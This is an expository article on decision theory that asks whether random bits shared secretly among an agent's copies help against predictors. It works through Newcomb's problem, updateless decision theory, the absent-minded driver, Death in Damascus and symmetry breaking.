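# Shared hidden randomness among an agent's copies, and whether it helps against predictors

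## Predictors, copies and policies

Shared hidden randomness is a string of random bits that every copy of an agent holds and that nobody else can read. The idea comes from decision theory about predictors, which forecast what an agent will choose and set the agent's payoffs according to the forecast. The predictor is usually called Omega. In many problems, Omega makes its forecast by running one or more copies of the agent before the agent acts. The agent could be a person, but copying is easier to picture if the agent is a computer program. A "copy" is then any running instance of that program, including one that Omega runs.

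### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Omega, the predictor, has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left that box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

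| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Omega could use any reliable method of prediction, but simulation is the simplest to reason about. Omega obtains the agent's program and runs it on the same input the agent will later receive. If this copy takes one box, Omega fills the opaque box. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so the copy and the agent make the same choice. Only two cells of the table are therefore possible, $1,000,000 for a one-boxer and $1,000 for a two-boxer.

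A less accurate predictor can also work by running a copy of the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as one that tosses a coin. On tails it runs a copy and fills the box only if the copy one-boxes. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and so is right half the time. One-boxing earns $750,000 on average and two-boxing earns $251,000. One-boxing earns more on average at any accuracy above 50.05%, so the puzzle does not depend on Omega being infallible.

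### Three decision theories

An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on that act, treating its own choice as evidence about the world. If it takes only the opaque box, it very probably gets $1 million, and if it takes both boxes, it probably gets $1,000. It therefore takes only the opaque box.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act would cause, and the contents of the box are already fixed. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) sets out the resulting argument. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, while taking only that box yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000, while taking only that box yields nothing. Taking both is better by $1,000 in either case, so a causal agent takes both and, if the predictor is good, usually gets $1,000.

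Causal decision theorists know that agents who follow their theory usually get only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, but most do not count this against the theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent. He holds that taking both is rational, while granting that almost everyone who takes just one leaves with a million. He treats the choice of which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximize its lifetime earnings as a separate question, and thinks the answer depends on the environment. Whether to give an agent's copies shared hidden bits is part of this design question, because someone has to supply the bits before the agent is copied.

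However, a causal agent may take one box if Omega predicts by running a copy of it, because the agent can't be sure that it isn't the copy. Suppose it gives each possibility a probability of one half, and the copy cares about the real agent's winnings. Taking one box causes Omega to put in the million if the agent is the copy, and costs $1,000 if it is the real agent. Cooper and colleagues calculate that one-boxing comes out ahead by $499,500 on average, so the agent takes one box.

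Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), treats the agent as a program S that receives an input X and returns an output Y. To choose Y, the agent considers what would follow if S returned Y everywhere it runs on X. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent does not first discard the possible worlds that X rules out. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and Omega's copy are both runs of S on the same input, so they return the same output. The agent gets $1 million if S returns "one box" and $1,000 if S returns "two boxes". The updateless agent therefore takes one box, without having to estimate which of the two runs it is.

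Evidential and updateless agents make the same choice in Newcomb's problem but different choices in counterfactual mugging. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100 and Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads gets nothing in return for paying. According to the reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the discussion forum where Dai worked out the theory, both causal and evidential agents refuse at this point, provided they give no weight to the chance that they are inside Omega's simulation. An updateless agent pays. If Omega predicts reliably, an agent that pays on heads ends with $0 half the time and $10,100 the other half, an average of $5,050, whereas an agent that refuses always ends with $100.

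### Choosing a policy

The agent earns the $5,050 by following a rule that covers both faces of the coin. A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that determines what every copy of the agent does on every input. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff, calculated as if it had not yet received any input, and then does what that policy prescribes for the input it actually receives.

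Dai's first formulation, now known as UDT 1.0, stopped slightly short of this. It picked the best output for each input separately, and Dai expected those choices to produce the best overall policy, but they don't always. In LessWrong's example, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The agent should choose $20 whatever the coin shows. But an agent that decides one input at a time has to guess what it would do on the other input. Suppose it thinks its counterpart would choose $20 with probability *p*, and treats that choice as independent of its own. Choosing $20 is then worth 20*p* and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − *p*), so the agent picks $10 whenever *p* is below one third. If its counterpart reasons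 the same way, each correctly expects the other to choose $10, and the agent receives $10 instead of $20.

Dai fixed the fault in February 2010 with a version called UDT 1.1, in a post entitled *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states both versions formally. Let *E* stand for a complete history of everything the agent cares about, *U*(*E*) for the utility of that history, and *M* for the probability that the agent assigns to it. In UDT 1.0, an agent that has received input *X* gives each possible output *Y* the score

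EU(*Y*, given *X*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) · *U*(*E*), summed over all histories *E*,

and returns the output with the highest score. In UDT 1.1 the agent scores whole functions *f* from inputs to outputs:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*), summed over all histories *E*.

The input does not appear in the second sum, so the agent can find the best function *f*\* once, before it has seen anything, and then return *f*\*(*X*) for whatever input *X* it receives. The coin example has two inputs and two outputs, which gives four functions. "Always $10" earns $10, "always $20" earns $20, and the two functions that respond to the coin earn nothing, so UDT 1.1 selects "always $20".

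In McAllister's statement, each *f* is an ordinary function, so it assigns exactly one output to each input. Two copies that receive the same input must therefore do the same thing, and anyone who can run a copy on that input can find out what the agent will do.

### Copies as one forgetful player

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider how many decision makers a problem with copies contains. They describe two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and ask whether one robot should act as though her decision controls both. They observe that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

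Suppose we treat each copy as a separate player. We can then use the standard solution concept of game theory, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In the coin example, "both choose $20" is a Nash equilibrium. "Both choose $10" is one too, because a player who switched to $20 alone would get nothing instead of $10. The equilibrium concept therefore does not rule out the worse outcome, even though both players want the same thing.

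The other option is to treat all the copies as a single player who chooses one policy for all of them. This fits the case better, because whoever writes the program writes it for every copy at once. But the copies cannot talk to one another, so at one decision point the player does not know what it saw or did at another. When two copies receive the same input, it cannot even tell which decision point it has reached. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, which means that at one decision point a player no longer knows something that it knew or did at an earlier one. A person who makes a choice, forgets it completely and then faces the same choice again is in the same position as two copies in separate rooms, because in both cases one rule has to cover decision points that the player cannot tell apart.

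Cooper and colleagues point out that the 75% predictor has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and remembers no earlier waking. If Omega's coin lands heads, the agent decides once, in front of the real boxes. If it lands tails, the agent decides twice, once in the simulation and once for real. Philosophers disagree about what the agent should believe while deciding. "Halfers" keep the probability of heads at one half, which leaves a one-in-four chance of being the simulated copy. "Thirders" give the three possible decision points equal probability, so the chance is one in three. The agent can choose a policy without settling this dispute, because the averages of $750,000 and $251,000 depend only on Omega's coin and the payoffs, not on the probability of being the copy.

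The two ways of thinking can also agree. According to Cooper and colleagues, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that when all the dependence comes from exact copies, the best policy is compatible with causal reasoning from thirder probabilities. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to more general kinds of dependence, assuming that once the policies are fixed, the actions at different decision points are statistically independent. They also show that the extension needs this assumption. One obvious way to violate it is to give all the copies the same random string.

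### What the predictor responds to

Schwarz warns the engineer about environments in which someone sets out to punish agents for using a particular decision theory. In Yudkowsky's example, a predictor checks at seven in the morning whether the agent follows some theory Q and, if so, leaves the opaque box empty whatever the agent is going to choose. Followers of Q do badly here, but not because of what they choose. To set such cases apart, Yudkowsky defines a decision-determined problem as one whose payoffs depend only on what the agent decides or would decide, and not on how its program reaches the decision. The payoffs can involve chance, since a predictor that fills the box for one-boxers with a probability of 90% still responds only to the agent's choice.

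Newcomb's problem meets this definition in its usual form, but Yudkowsky notes that it did not in Nozick's original paper. Nozick added in a footnote that if Omega predicts the agent will decide by tossing a coin, Omega leaves the box empty. An agent that takes one box because the coin came up heads therefore does worse than an agent that takes one box after thinking it over. Yudkowsky removes this clause by stipulating that either the agent has no coin or Omega can predict how the coin will land, which rules out random bits that Omega cannot read.

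Whether an agent should want such bits depends partly on Omega's goals. In Newcomb's problem, Omega is not an opponent, and a one-boxer gets rich because Omega can predict its choice. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, and in its only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each move with probability one third. A deterministic program loses every round against an opponent who can run a copy of it beforehand.

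A random choice would protect the program in that game. But if each copy tosses its own coin, the copies will sometimes disagree, and in a problem like the one with the $10 and the $20, they get nothing when they disagree. A contributor to a 2015 discussion of updateless decision theory proposed giving all the copies one secret "password" so that they could choose randomly and still agree. Would the agent do better if all its copies held the same random bits and the predictor could not read them?

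## Private and shared randomness, and when each can help

Random bits can keep others from predicting an agent's choice, and they can make its copies act differently from one another. Shared bits can hide a choice, but copies that see the same input and hold the same bits always act alike. Private bits can do both, but copies that use them sometimes disagree when they should agree.

### Definitions

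Suppose a problem contains *n* copies of the agent. Copy *i* receives an input *xᵢ*, which is everything it sees when it has to decide. Before any copy runs, someone draws a random string *r* and gives it to all of them. Each copy also draws a string *sᵢ* of its own, independent of *r* and of the other copies' strings. Since all the copies run the same program *f*, copy *i* takes the action

*aᵢ* = *f*(*xᵢ*, *r*, *sᵢ*).

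The string *r* is the shared randomness and the strings *sᵢ* are the private randomness. An agent uses only shared bits if *f* ignores *sᵢ*, and only private bits if *f* ignores *r*. The definition does not specify who else can read *r*. The shared bits are hidden if only the copies can read *r*.

Random bits count as shared if the copies end up with the same ones, wherever the bits come from. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes choosing one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. Until you work out the sum, the result is as uncertain to you as a coin toss. But any copy of you has the same phone number and gets the same sum. The phone number is therefore a shared string, and a predictor who runs a copy learns the result. A real coin may not hide your choice either. Neal points out that a predictor who simulates your thoughts must also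 simulate the room you are in, and may reproduce the way your coin lands.

Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, build this distinction into a diagram language for decision problems. In their language, tossing a coin twice is a different process from tossing it once and copying the result. Private bits correspond to separate tosses and shared bits to a copied result.

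If *f* uses only shared bits, each value of *r* turns it into a deterministic policy, so drawing *r* picks one policy at random, which every copy follows. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. If *f* uses only private bits, the agent randomises independently at each decision point, which they call a behaviour strategy. An agent with both kinds of bits picks a behaviour strategy at random.

In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that mixed and behaviour strategies are interchangeable for a player with perfect recall, who remembers everything it knew and did earlier. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice, and wants to go left both times with probability one half and right both times with probability one half. A mixed strategy does this with one coin toss at the start. A behaviour strategy can do it by tossing a coin at the first choice and repeating that choice at the second,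 but only if the player remembers the first choice. Kuhn showed that without perfect recall, some mixed strategies have no equivalent behaviour strategy.

Two copies that receive the same input have no such memory. If each uses its own coin to go left with probability *p*, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so they can't reliably match unless *p* is 0 or 1. If they share a coin, they always match, so one can never go left while the other goes right.

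### The averaging argument

In many problems, a simple argument shows that shared bits are useless. Let *V*(π) be the expected payoff when every copy follows the policy π, averaged over the chance events in the problem and over any private coins. Once someone has drawn *r*, all the copies follow a particular policy, which we can call πᵣ. Assume that the payoff depends on *r* only through what the copies holding *r* do. The agent's expected payoff is then

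Σ P(*r*) · *V*(πᵣ), summed over all strings *r*.

This is an average of the values *V*(πᵣ), so it can't exceed the largest of them. The programmer can therefore find the string *r*\* with the highest value and write it into the program in place of the random draw. The resulting fixed policy does at least as well as randomizing with shared bits.

The problem with the $10 and the $20, in which the agent gets nothing if its two choices differ, illustrates the argument. Always choosing $20 earns $20. A fair shared coin that picks one amount for both choices earns $15 on average, and fair private coins average only $7.50 because the choices differ half the time.

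Adding a predictor does not by itself invalidate the argument. If Omega runs a copy that holds *r*, Omega's response is part of what happens when the copies follow πᵣ, so *V*(πᵣ) already accounts for it.

The argument fails when someone responds to the policy without knowing *r*. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can read the program but not the string, a program that uses *r* to choose each move with equal probability breaks even on average. If the programmer instead writes a fixed string into the program, it loses every round, whichever string is used. The random policy's payoff is therefore not an average of the fixed policies' payoffs. An agent can do better with shared bits than with any policy that ignores them only if someone responds to its policy in this way.

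The same argument works against private bits only if every copy receives a different input. In that case, we can fix the strings *s*₁ to *sₙ* at the values that give the best result and write them all into the program, which can look up the string for each input. If two copies receive the same input, the program has no way to determine which copy should use *s*₁ and which should use *s*₂. Private bits can therefore beat every deterministic policy when the same input can occur more than once in a single run, even if nobody is trying to outguess the agent.

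Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a lone decision maker with perfect recall never does strictly better by randomising, while one with imperfect recall sometimes has to randomise to do well. This follows from their algebra, in which the expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions. If no run of the problem presents the same input twice, the polynomial is linear in the probabilities for any one input, so it has a maximum where those probabilities are 0 or 1. If an input can recur, its probabilities can multiply one another, and the maximum can lie between 0 and 1.

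### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, from 1997, has a curve of this kind. A driver is going home on a motorway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous district, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night at a hotel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

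The driver at the first exit and the driver at the second are copies running the same program on the same input, although the second runs only if the first drives on. A deterministic policy must therefore choose the same action at both exits. Always exiting earns 0, because the driver leaves at the first exit, and always continuing earns 1.

Now let him toss a fresh coin at each exit and continue with probability *p*. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and he reaches the hotel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

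4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. At that value he gets home two times in nine, reaches the hotel four times in nine and ends up in the dangerous district one time in three. His expected payoff is 4/3, better than either deterministic policy.

A shared coin doesn't help the driver. Suppose he tosses a coin before setting out, writes "exit" or "continue" on a card depending on the result, and follows the card at each exit. He either leaves at the first exit and gets 0 or passes both and gets 1, so he never gets home and his expected payoff is at most 1. Nobody is predicting the driver, so he has nothing to gain from hiding his choice. The fresh coin helps only because it sometimes makes him act differently at the two exits.

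Finding the best probabilities for the coin can be difficult. Tewolde and colleagues show that computing the best behaviour strategy is NP-hard (so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case), even if all the decision points look alike and no run lasts more than three moves. The best deterministic policy in such a problem is easy to find, because one only has to try each action once.

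### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought this problem into decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay where he is or flee to Aleppo. Death will go to whichever city is written in his appointment book, and that entry was based on a reliable prediction of where the man will be. Whichever city the man decides on, he then has reason to think he would be safer in the other.

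Suppose Omega writes the appointment book by running a copy of the man, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0. If the man follows a deterministic policy, the copy goes to the same city as he does, so he always dies.

With a fair private coin, the man survives half the time. Suppose he goes to Aleppo with probability *p*, and tosses the coin only after Omega has made its prediction. Omega's copy tosses its own coin, and Omega sends Death wherever the copy goes. The man survives if the two coins disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals one half. Omega can't reduce that chance by examining the program instead of running it. If it sends Death to the likelier city, the man survives whenever he goes to the other one, and with a fair coin that also has probability one half.

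If the copy and the man read the same coin, the man never survives. Both go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails, so Death is always waiting where the man is. The averaging argument applies again, with *V*(πᵣ) equal to zero for every *r*. Tossing the coin a week in advance and locking the result in a safe doesn't help if Omega's copy can open the safe too.

Shared bits would help if Omega had to run its copy without the real string, which is one possible meaning of "hidden". A fair shared bit would then save the man half the time, but a private coin already does that without anyone having to supply it.

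### Newcomb's problem with several simulations

If Omega runs a single copy of the agent in Newcomb's problem, the agent gains nothing by tossing a coin. Neal considers a predictor that can't simulate a person perfectly, so it runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. He supposes that the real participant and the simulated ones each take one box with probability *p*, using separate coins.

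At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two of them can do so, and the second covers the case in which all three do. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 with probability *q*, and the participant collects the additional $1,000 with probability 1 − *p*. The expected payoff is

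*U*(*p*) = 1,000,000(3*p*² − 2*p*³) + 1,000(1 − *p*).

Its slope is 6,000,000*p*(1 − *p*) − 1,000, which is zero when *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6,000. The larger solution, *p*\* = 0.999833, gives the maximum, so the participant takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The expected payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always taking one box.

The eight cents arise because a single simulation that takes both boxes can't change the majority. If the participant takes both boxes with a small probability ε, the expected gain from the extra $1,000 is $1,000ε. The opaque box is empty only if at least two simulations take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3ε², so the expected loss is about $3,000,000ε². At ε = 1/6,000, the gain is nearly 17 cents and the loss is a little over 8. If ε is more than about 1/3,000, the loss is larger than the gain, and the participant would do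 better never to take both boxes.

Neal also checks that the participants themselves would want to use this coin. As with a single copy, they can't tell whether they are real (probability 1/4, on Neal's count) or simulated (probability 3/4). The difference is that a simulation's choice now matters only when the other two simulations are split, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected advantage of taking one box is

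−(1/4) · 1,000 + (3/4) · 2*p*(1 − *p*) · 1,000,000,

which is zero at exactly the same *p*\*. At that probability they have no reason to regret the coin's verdict, whichever way it lands.

Neal argues that the benefit refutes the idea that the real and simulated participants are the same person and must make the same choice. The example shows that an agent can lose money by treating them as making one joint choice of action. But it is not evidence against choosing one policy for all of them, since all four use the same *p*, which the agent could have found by calculating *U* beforehand.

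The gain disappears if all four participants read one shared string. For any string, either they all take one box and the real participant gets $1,000,000, or they all take both and he gets $1,000, so his average can't exceed $1,000,000. Omega also learns nothing from the second and third simulations, because they do whatever the first one did.

### How the predictor responds to a coin

The gain is only eight cents, but the same calculation gives a larger gain when Omega runs more simulations, as long as each one tosses its own coin.

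| How Omega decides whether to fill the box | Best probability of one-boxing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One simulation | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Majority of 3 simulations | 0.9998 | $1,000,000.08 |
| Majority of 5 simulations | 0.994 | $1,000,003.87 |
| Majority of 101 simulations | 0.703 | about $1,000,287 |
| Fills the box whenever *p* exceeds 1/2 | just above 0.5 | almost $1,000,500 |

With one simulation, the chance that Omega fills the box is simply *p*, so the payoff is a straight line and the best policy lies at one end of it. An unreliable predictor can respond in the same way. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, test a learning agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the clear box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent can choose any probability *p*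 of one-boxing. A predictor of accuracy α reads *p* and predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's expected payoff is therefore

10[*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*),

and each unit of *p* adds 20α − 11 to it. If α is above 0.55, the agent should always take one box, and if α is below 0.55, it should always take both. At exactly 0.55 every value of *p* earns $5.50. A coin never earns more than the better of the two fixed choices. As Aryal and colleagues note, this is not true of all problems with predictors, and some versions of Death in Damascus do require a mixed policy.

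At the other extreme is a predictor that reads *p* and fills the box whenever one-boxing is the more likely choice. An agent that takes one box with a probability just above one half always finds $1,000,000, and almost half the time it collects the other $1,000 as well. Its average payoff approaches $1,000,500 as the probability approaches one half. The predictor correctly identifies the more likely choice but is still wrong about the agent's actual choice almost half the time.

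No fixed number of simulations can exactly reproduce a rule that jumps from "empty" to "full" at one half. Cooper and colleagues prove that a predictor's response can come from a fixed number of independent samples of the agent's actions only if the response is a polynomial in the probabilities of those actions. This rule is not a polynomial, although a majority vote comes closer to it as the number of simulations grows. However, Cooper and colleagues point out that a predictor with the agent's source code may not need to sample at all. It could run one simulation, track each point at which the program calls for a random number, and calculate the probabilities directly.

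Hidden shared bits work against such a predictor too. If the program takes one box on just over half of the possible strings, and Omega can't tell which string the agent holds, Omega sees a probability just above one half and fills the box. The averaging argument does not apply because Omega responds to the policy without knowing *r*. But the agent would earn the same amount with a private coin, so it gains nothing by sharing the bits.

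### Nozick's rule

Under Nozick's footnote, Omega leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise, which rules out all of these gains. For an agent that takes both boxes once in 6,000 times, this rule lowers the expected payoff from $1,000,000.08 to about 17 cents.

Neal sees no good reason for the rule that the box is left empty if the agent randomises. He observes that people often randomise when they play games, and compares the rule to leaving the box empty for anyone who used logarithms while deliberating, which would seem odd. His complaint fits Yudkowsky's observation that the rule stops the problem from being decision-determined.

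The rule does, however, address a difficulty that appears in Neal's own analysis. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can distinguish the two groups will predict one-boxing for the first and two-boxing for the second, and will be right 80% of the time. A participant who has decided to take one box with probability 0.8 can therefore work out that the million is already in the box. If her coin then lands on taking both boxes, she knows that the prediction was wrong. Her final act is no longer evidence about the contents, and Newcomb's problem is a puzzle because of that link between act and contents.

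So Nozick had a reason to exclude coins, but his rule is stricter than necessary. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, a predictor that fills the box with the same probability gives the agent no reason to toss a coin. Neal attributes this version to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and notes that the predictor's accuracy can fall to one half against an agent that randomises. A predictor could also run three simulations and fill the box only if the agent takes one box in all of them. The expected payoff is then 1,000,000*p*³ + 1,000(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1, so the agent should never randomise. Both predictors respond only to what the agent would do, and an agent that takes both boxes once in 6,000 times can still expect nearly the whole million from either.

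A predictor that only compares its simulations will also fail to detect most randomisers of that kind, because at Neal's *p*\*, all three simulations take one box about 99.95% of the time. It would never detect an agent that uses only shared bits, since the agent's copies always agree, but that agent would gain nothing from avoiding detection.

Private coins can still help when the predictor punishes disagreement. Cooper and colleagues describe a variant of the Adversarial Offer in which the agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or decline. The predictor runs four simulations. If they all take the same box, it puts $3 in the other one. If they all decline, it puts $3 in a box chosen at random, and if they disagree, it leaves both boxes empty. A deterministic agent does best by declining, which earns nothing. The best policy with private coins is to take a box about 4.6% of the time,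 favouring one box over the other by roughly four to one. The four simulations then usually all decline, so when the real agent does take a box, one of the two usually contains $3. The policy earns about one cent on average. With shared bits alone, the simulations all do exactly what the real agent does, so any box it takes is empty and it can again earn no more than zero.

### Copies that must act differently

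In all the problems where a private coin beat a shared one, the agent wanted copies with the same input to do different things. The driver wants to continue at one exit and leave at the next. The man in Damascus wants to choose a different city from his copy. In Newcomb's problem, the best outcome is $1,001,000, which the agent gets if the simulations take one box and the real agent takes both. Computer scientists who study networks of identical machines call this task symmetry breaking.

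In the simplest case, two copies of an agent sit in identical rooms, each with a left and a right button, and the agent gets $1 if the copies press different buttons. Under a deterministic policy, both copies press the same button and the agent earns nothing. A shared random string of any length doesn't help, because both copies still run the same program on the same input. If each copy flips its own fair coin instead, they press different buttons half the time, and the agent earns 50 cents on average.

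The copies can do better if they can communicate, but only if they also have private random bits. Otherwise, they would send each other identical messages. With private bits, each copy can draw a random *k*-bit number and send it to the other, and the copy with the smaller number presses left. This fails only if the two numbers are equal, which has a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ. For ten bits, that is less than one in a thousand.

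Tewolde and colleagues give a practical example, a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones and can't contact its operator until the end of the day. The operator wants to find out which content people like. A deterministic program would show every user the same thing, and the operator would learn very little, so each phone should pick its content at random. Sending all the phones the same random seed in the morning would not help if the seed were the program's only input, because every phone would then make the same recommendation.

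The phones would not need randomness if each had a serial number that the program could read. Phones with even numbers could show one item and phones with odd numbers another, which would split the users more evenly than coin tosses would. A serial number gives each copy a different input, so a deterministic policy can assign each a different action. Private bits can also give different inputs to copies without serial numbers, but less reliably, since two copies may draw the same bits by chance.

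## What it means for the bits to be hidden

Even if only the copies can read the shared bits, Omega can sometimes find out what the agent will do with them by running a copy that holds the bits and watching what it does. Whether hidden bits protect an agent therefore depends on what else Omega can see.

### Four situations

An agent that uses only shared bits takes an action *f*(*x*, *r*) that depends on the input *x* and the shared string *r*. Omega knows *x* and could have any of four kinds of access to *r*.

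| Situation | What Omega has | What Omega learns about the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The program and the string | The choice itself, and every later choice that depends on the string |
| Sealed copy | A copy that holds the string, which Omega can run but not open | The choice itself, for any input Omega gives the copy |
| Known odds | The program and the probability of each string | The probability of each choice |
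| Fresh bits | A copy that holds a newly drawn string | One sample choice, independent of the agent's own |

Only full access violates the definition of hidden bits, but Omega learns as much about the choice at hand from a sealed copy as from full access. The 2015 proposal describes a sealed copy, because the agent receives its password before Omega copies the agent.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between two kinds of simulation. In its example, Bob sends a robot to play a game against Alice, who can pay a fee to simulate the robot before she moves. In pure-strategy simulation, which matches the case of a sealed copy, Alice learns which strategy the robot's random draw will select. In mixed-strategy simulation, which matches the case of known odds, she learns only the probability of each strategy.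 Either way, she then plays her best response. The paper is mainly about when simulation makes both players better off, but the distinction applies to any predictor.

Suppose the robot plays rock-paper-scissors against Alice, using an internal random number generator to choose each move with probability one third. Alice wins every round with pure-strategy simulation, but with mixed-strategy simulation she learns only that each move has probability one third, which doesn't help her win.

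Bob could produce the same odds by choosing at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Mixed-strategy simulation would then reveal the move, because the robot Bob sends can make only one. For the same reason, an agent's shared string has to stay outside any part of the agent that Omega can inspect.

Kovařík and colleagues leave simulators that draw random samples to future work, but a small example shows how running a copy with fresh bits compares with knowing the odds. Suppose the robot plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. With a sealed copy, Alice wins every round. If she knows only the odds, she always plays paper, wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, and so averages 1/4. If she runs one copy with fresh bits and plays whatever beats its move, she averages only 1/16,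 because the robot often makes a different move from the copy. She could raise her average to nearly 1/4 by running many such copies to estimate the odds.

If an agent tosses private coins, any copy Omega runs has fresh bits, because it tosses its own.

Sealing a copy protects only what the program never reveals in its output, so a sealed copy can even reveal the string itself. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Bob puts his profits into a password-protected account. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice can predict the password and steal the money. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that Bob will generate the password at random, so she still has to guess it.

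### Newcomb's problem in each situation

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000 in all four situations, whatever string it holds.

Suppose instead that the agent uses its string to take one box with probability *p*. If Omega has full access or a sealed copy, it fills the opaque box exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent's average payoff is

1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*).

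The average is the same if Omega runs one copy with fresh bits, so randomising doesn't pay in either case, but the individual outcomes differ. At *p* = 1/2, where both averages are $500,500, an agent facing a sealed copy gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000. An agent facing a copy with fresh bits is equally likely to get $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 or nothing.

If Omega knows only the odds, the result depends on its rule for filling the box, and a private coin does as well as hidden shared bits.

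Newcomb's problem is therefore unchanged if the agent receives its bits before Omega copies it. The copy still does what the agent does. A causal agent also keeps its reason to take one box, because both runs see the same string and neither can use it to tell whether it is the original or the copy. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* extends this reason to human participants. On a functionalist view, the right kind of processing is enough for consciousness, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of you is another conscious being, and you can't rule out being the simulation.

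If the agent instead receives the string only after Omega makes the copy, the copy lacks it. The same program can then take one box when run as the copy and both boxes when run as the agent, who collects $1,001,000. A causal agent would do this without any prior plan, provided the copy cares about the agent's winnings. The copy can tell from the missing string that it is the copy, so it takes only the opaque box to get Omega to fill that box for the agent. The agent has the string and so knows it is real, which leads it to take both boxes.

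But Omega is no longer simulating the agent it faces, because it has run the program under conditions that the agent never meets. This breaks the link between the agent's choice and the box's contents that Newcomb's problem depends on. Omega could restore some of that link by giving its copy a string drawn from the same distribution. Neither run could then tell from its string whether it was the copy, and the calculation for fresh bits would apply.

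Some predictors never run a copy. Neal describes one that sorts people into categories, such as college-educated people with high blood pressure, and predicts whichever choice has been more common in the person's category. A participant can't influence this predictor by hiding bits, because it never examines how she makes her choice. Neal argues that she should take both boxes.

### How secrecy runs out

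An agent that meets Omega repeatedly gives away some of its string each time it acts. Entropy measures how much remains hidden. A string of *k* fair coin tosses has an entropy of *k* bits, and seeing an action chosen from *m* options reveals at most log₂ *m* bits on average. That is one bit for two options and about 1.58 for three. If Omega knows the program and has seen *n* actions, the entropy that remains is on average at least

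*H*(*r*) − *n* log₂ *m*,

where *H*(*r*) is the entropy of the string at the start.

An agent could make its string last longer by acting more predictably, but in a game like rock-paper-scissors that would let its opponent exploit it. To be completely unpredictable, it has to play rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, given everything its opponent has seen, and every round then reveals the full 1.58 bits. A string of 100 fair bits therefore lasts at most 63 rounds. If Omega has a sealed copy, the string may run out sooner, because Omega can run the copy on many inputs and learn from each output before the agent acts.

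Copies that can't communicate can't replace the bits they use up, since their private coins won't always agree. So whoever builds the agent has to supply in advance enough shared bits for all its encounters.

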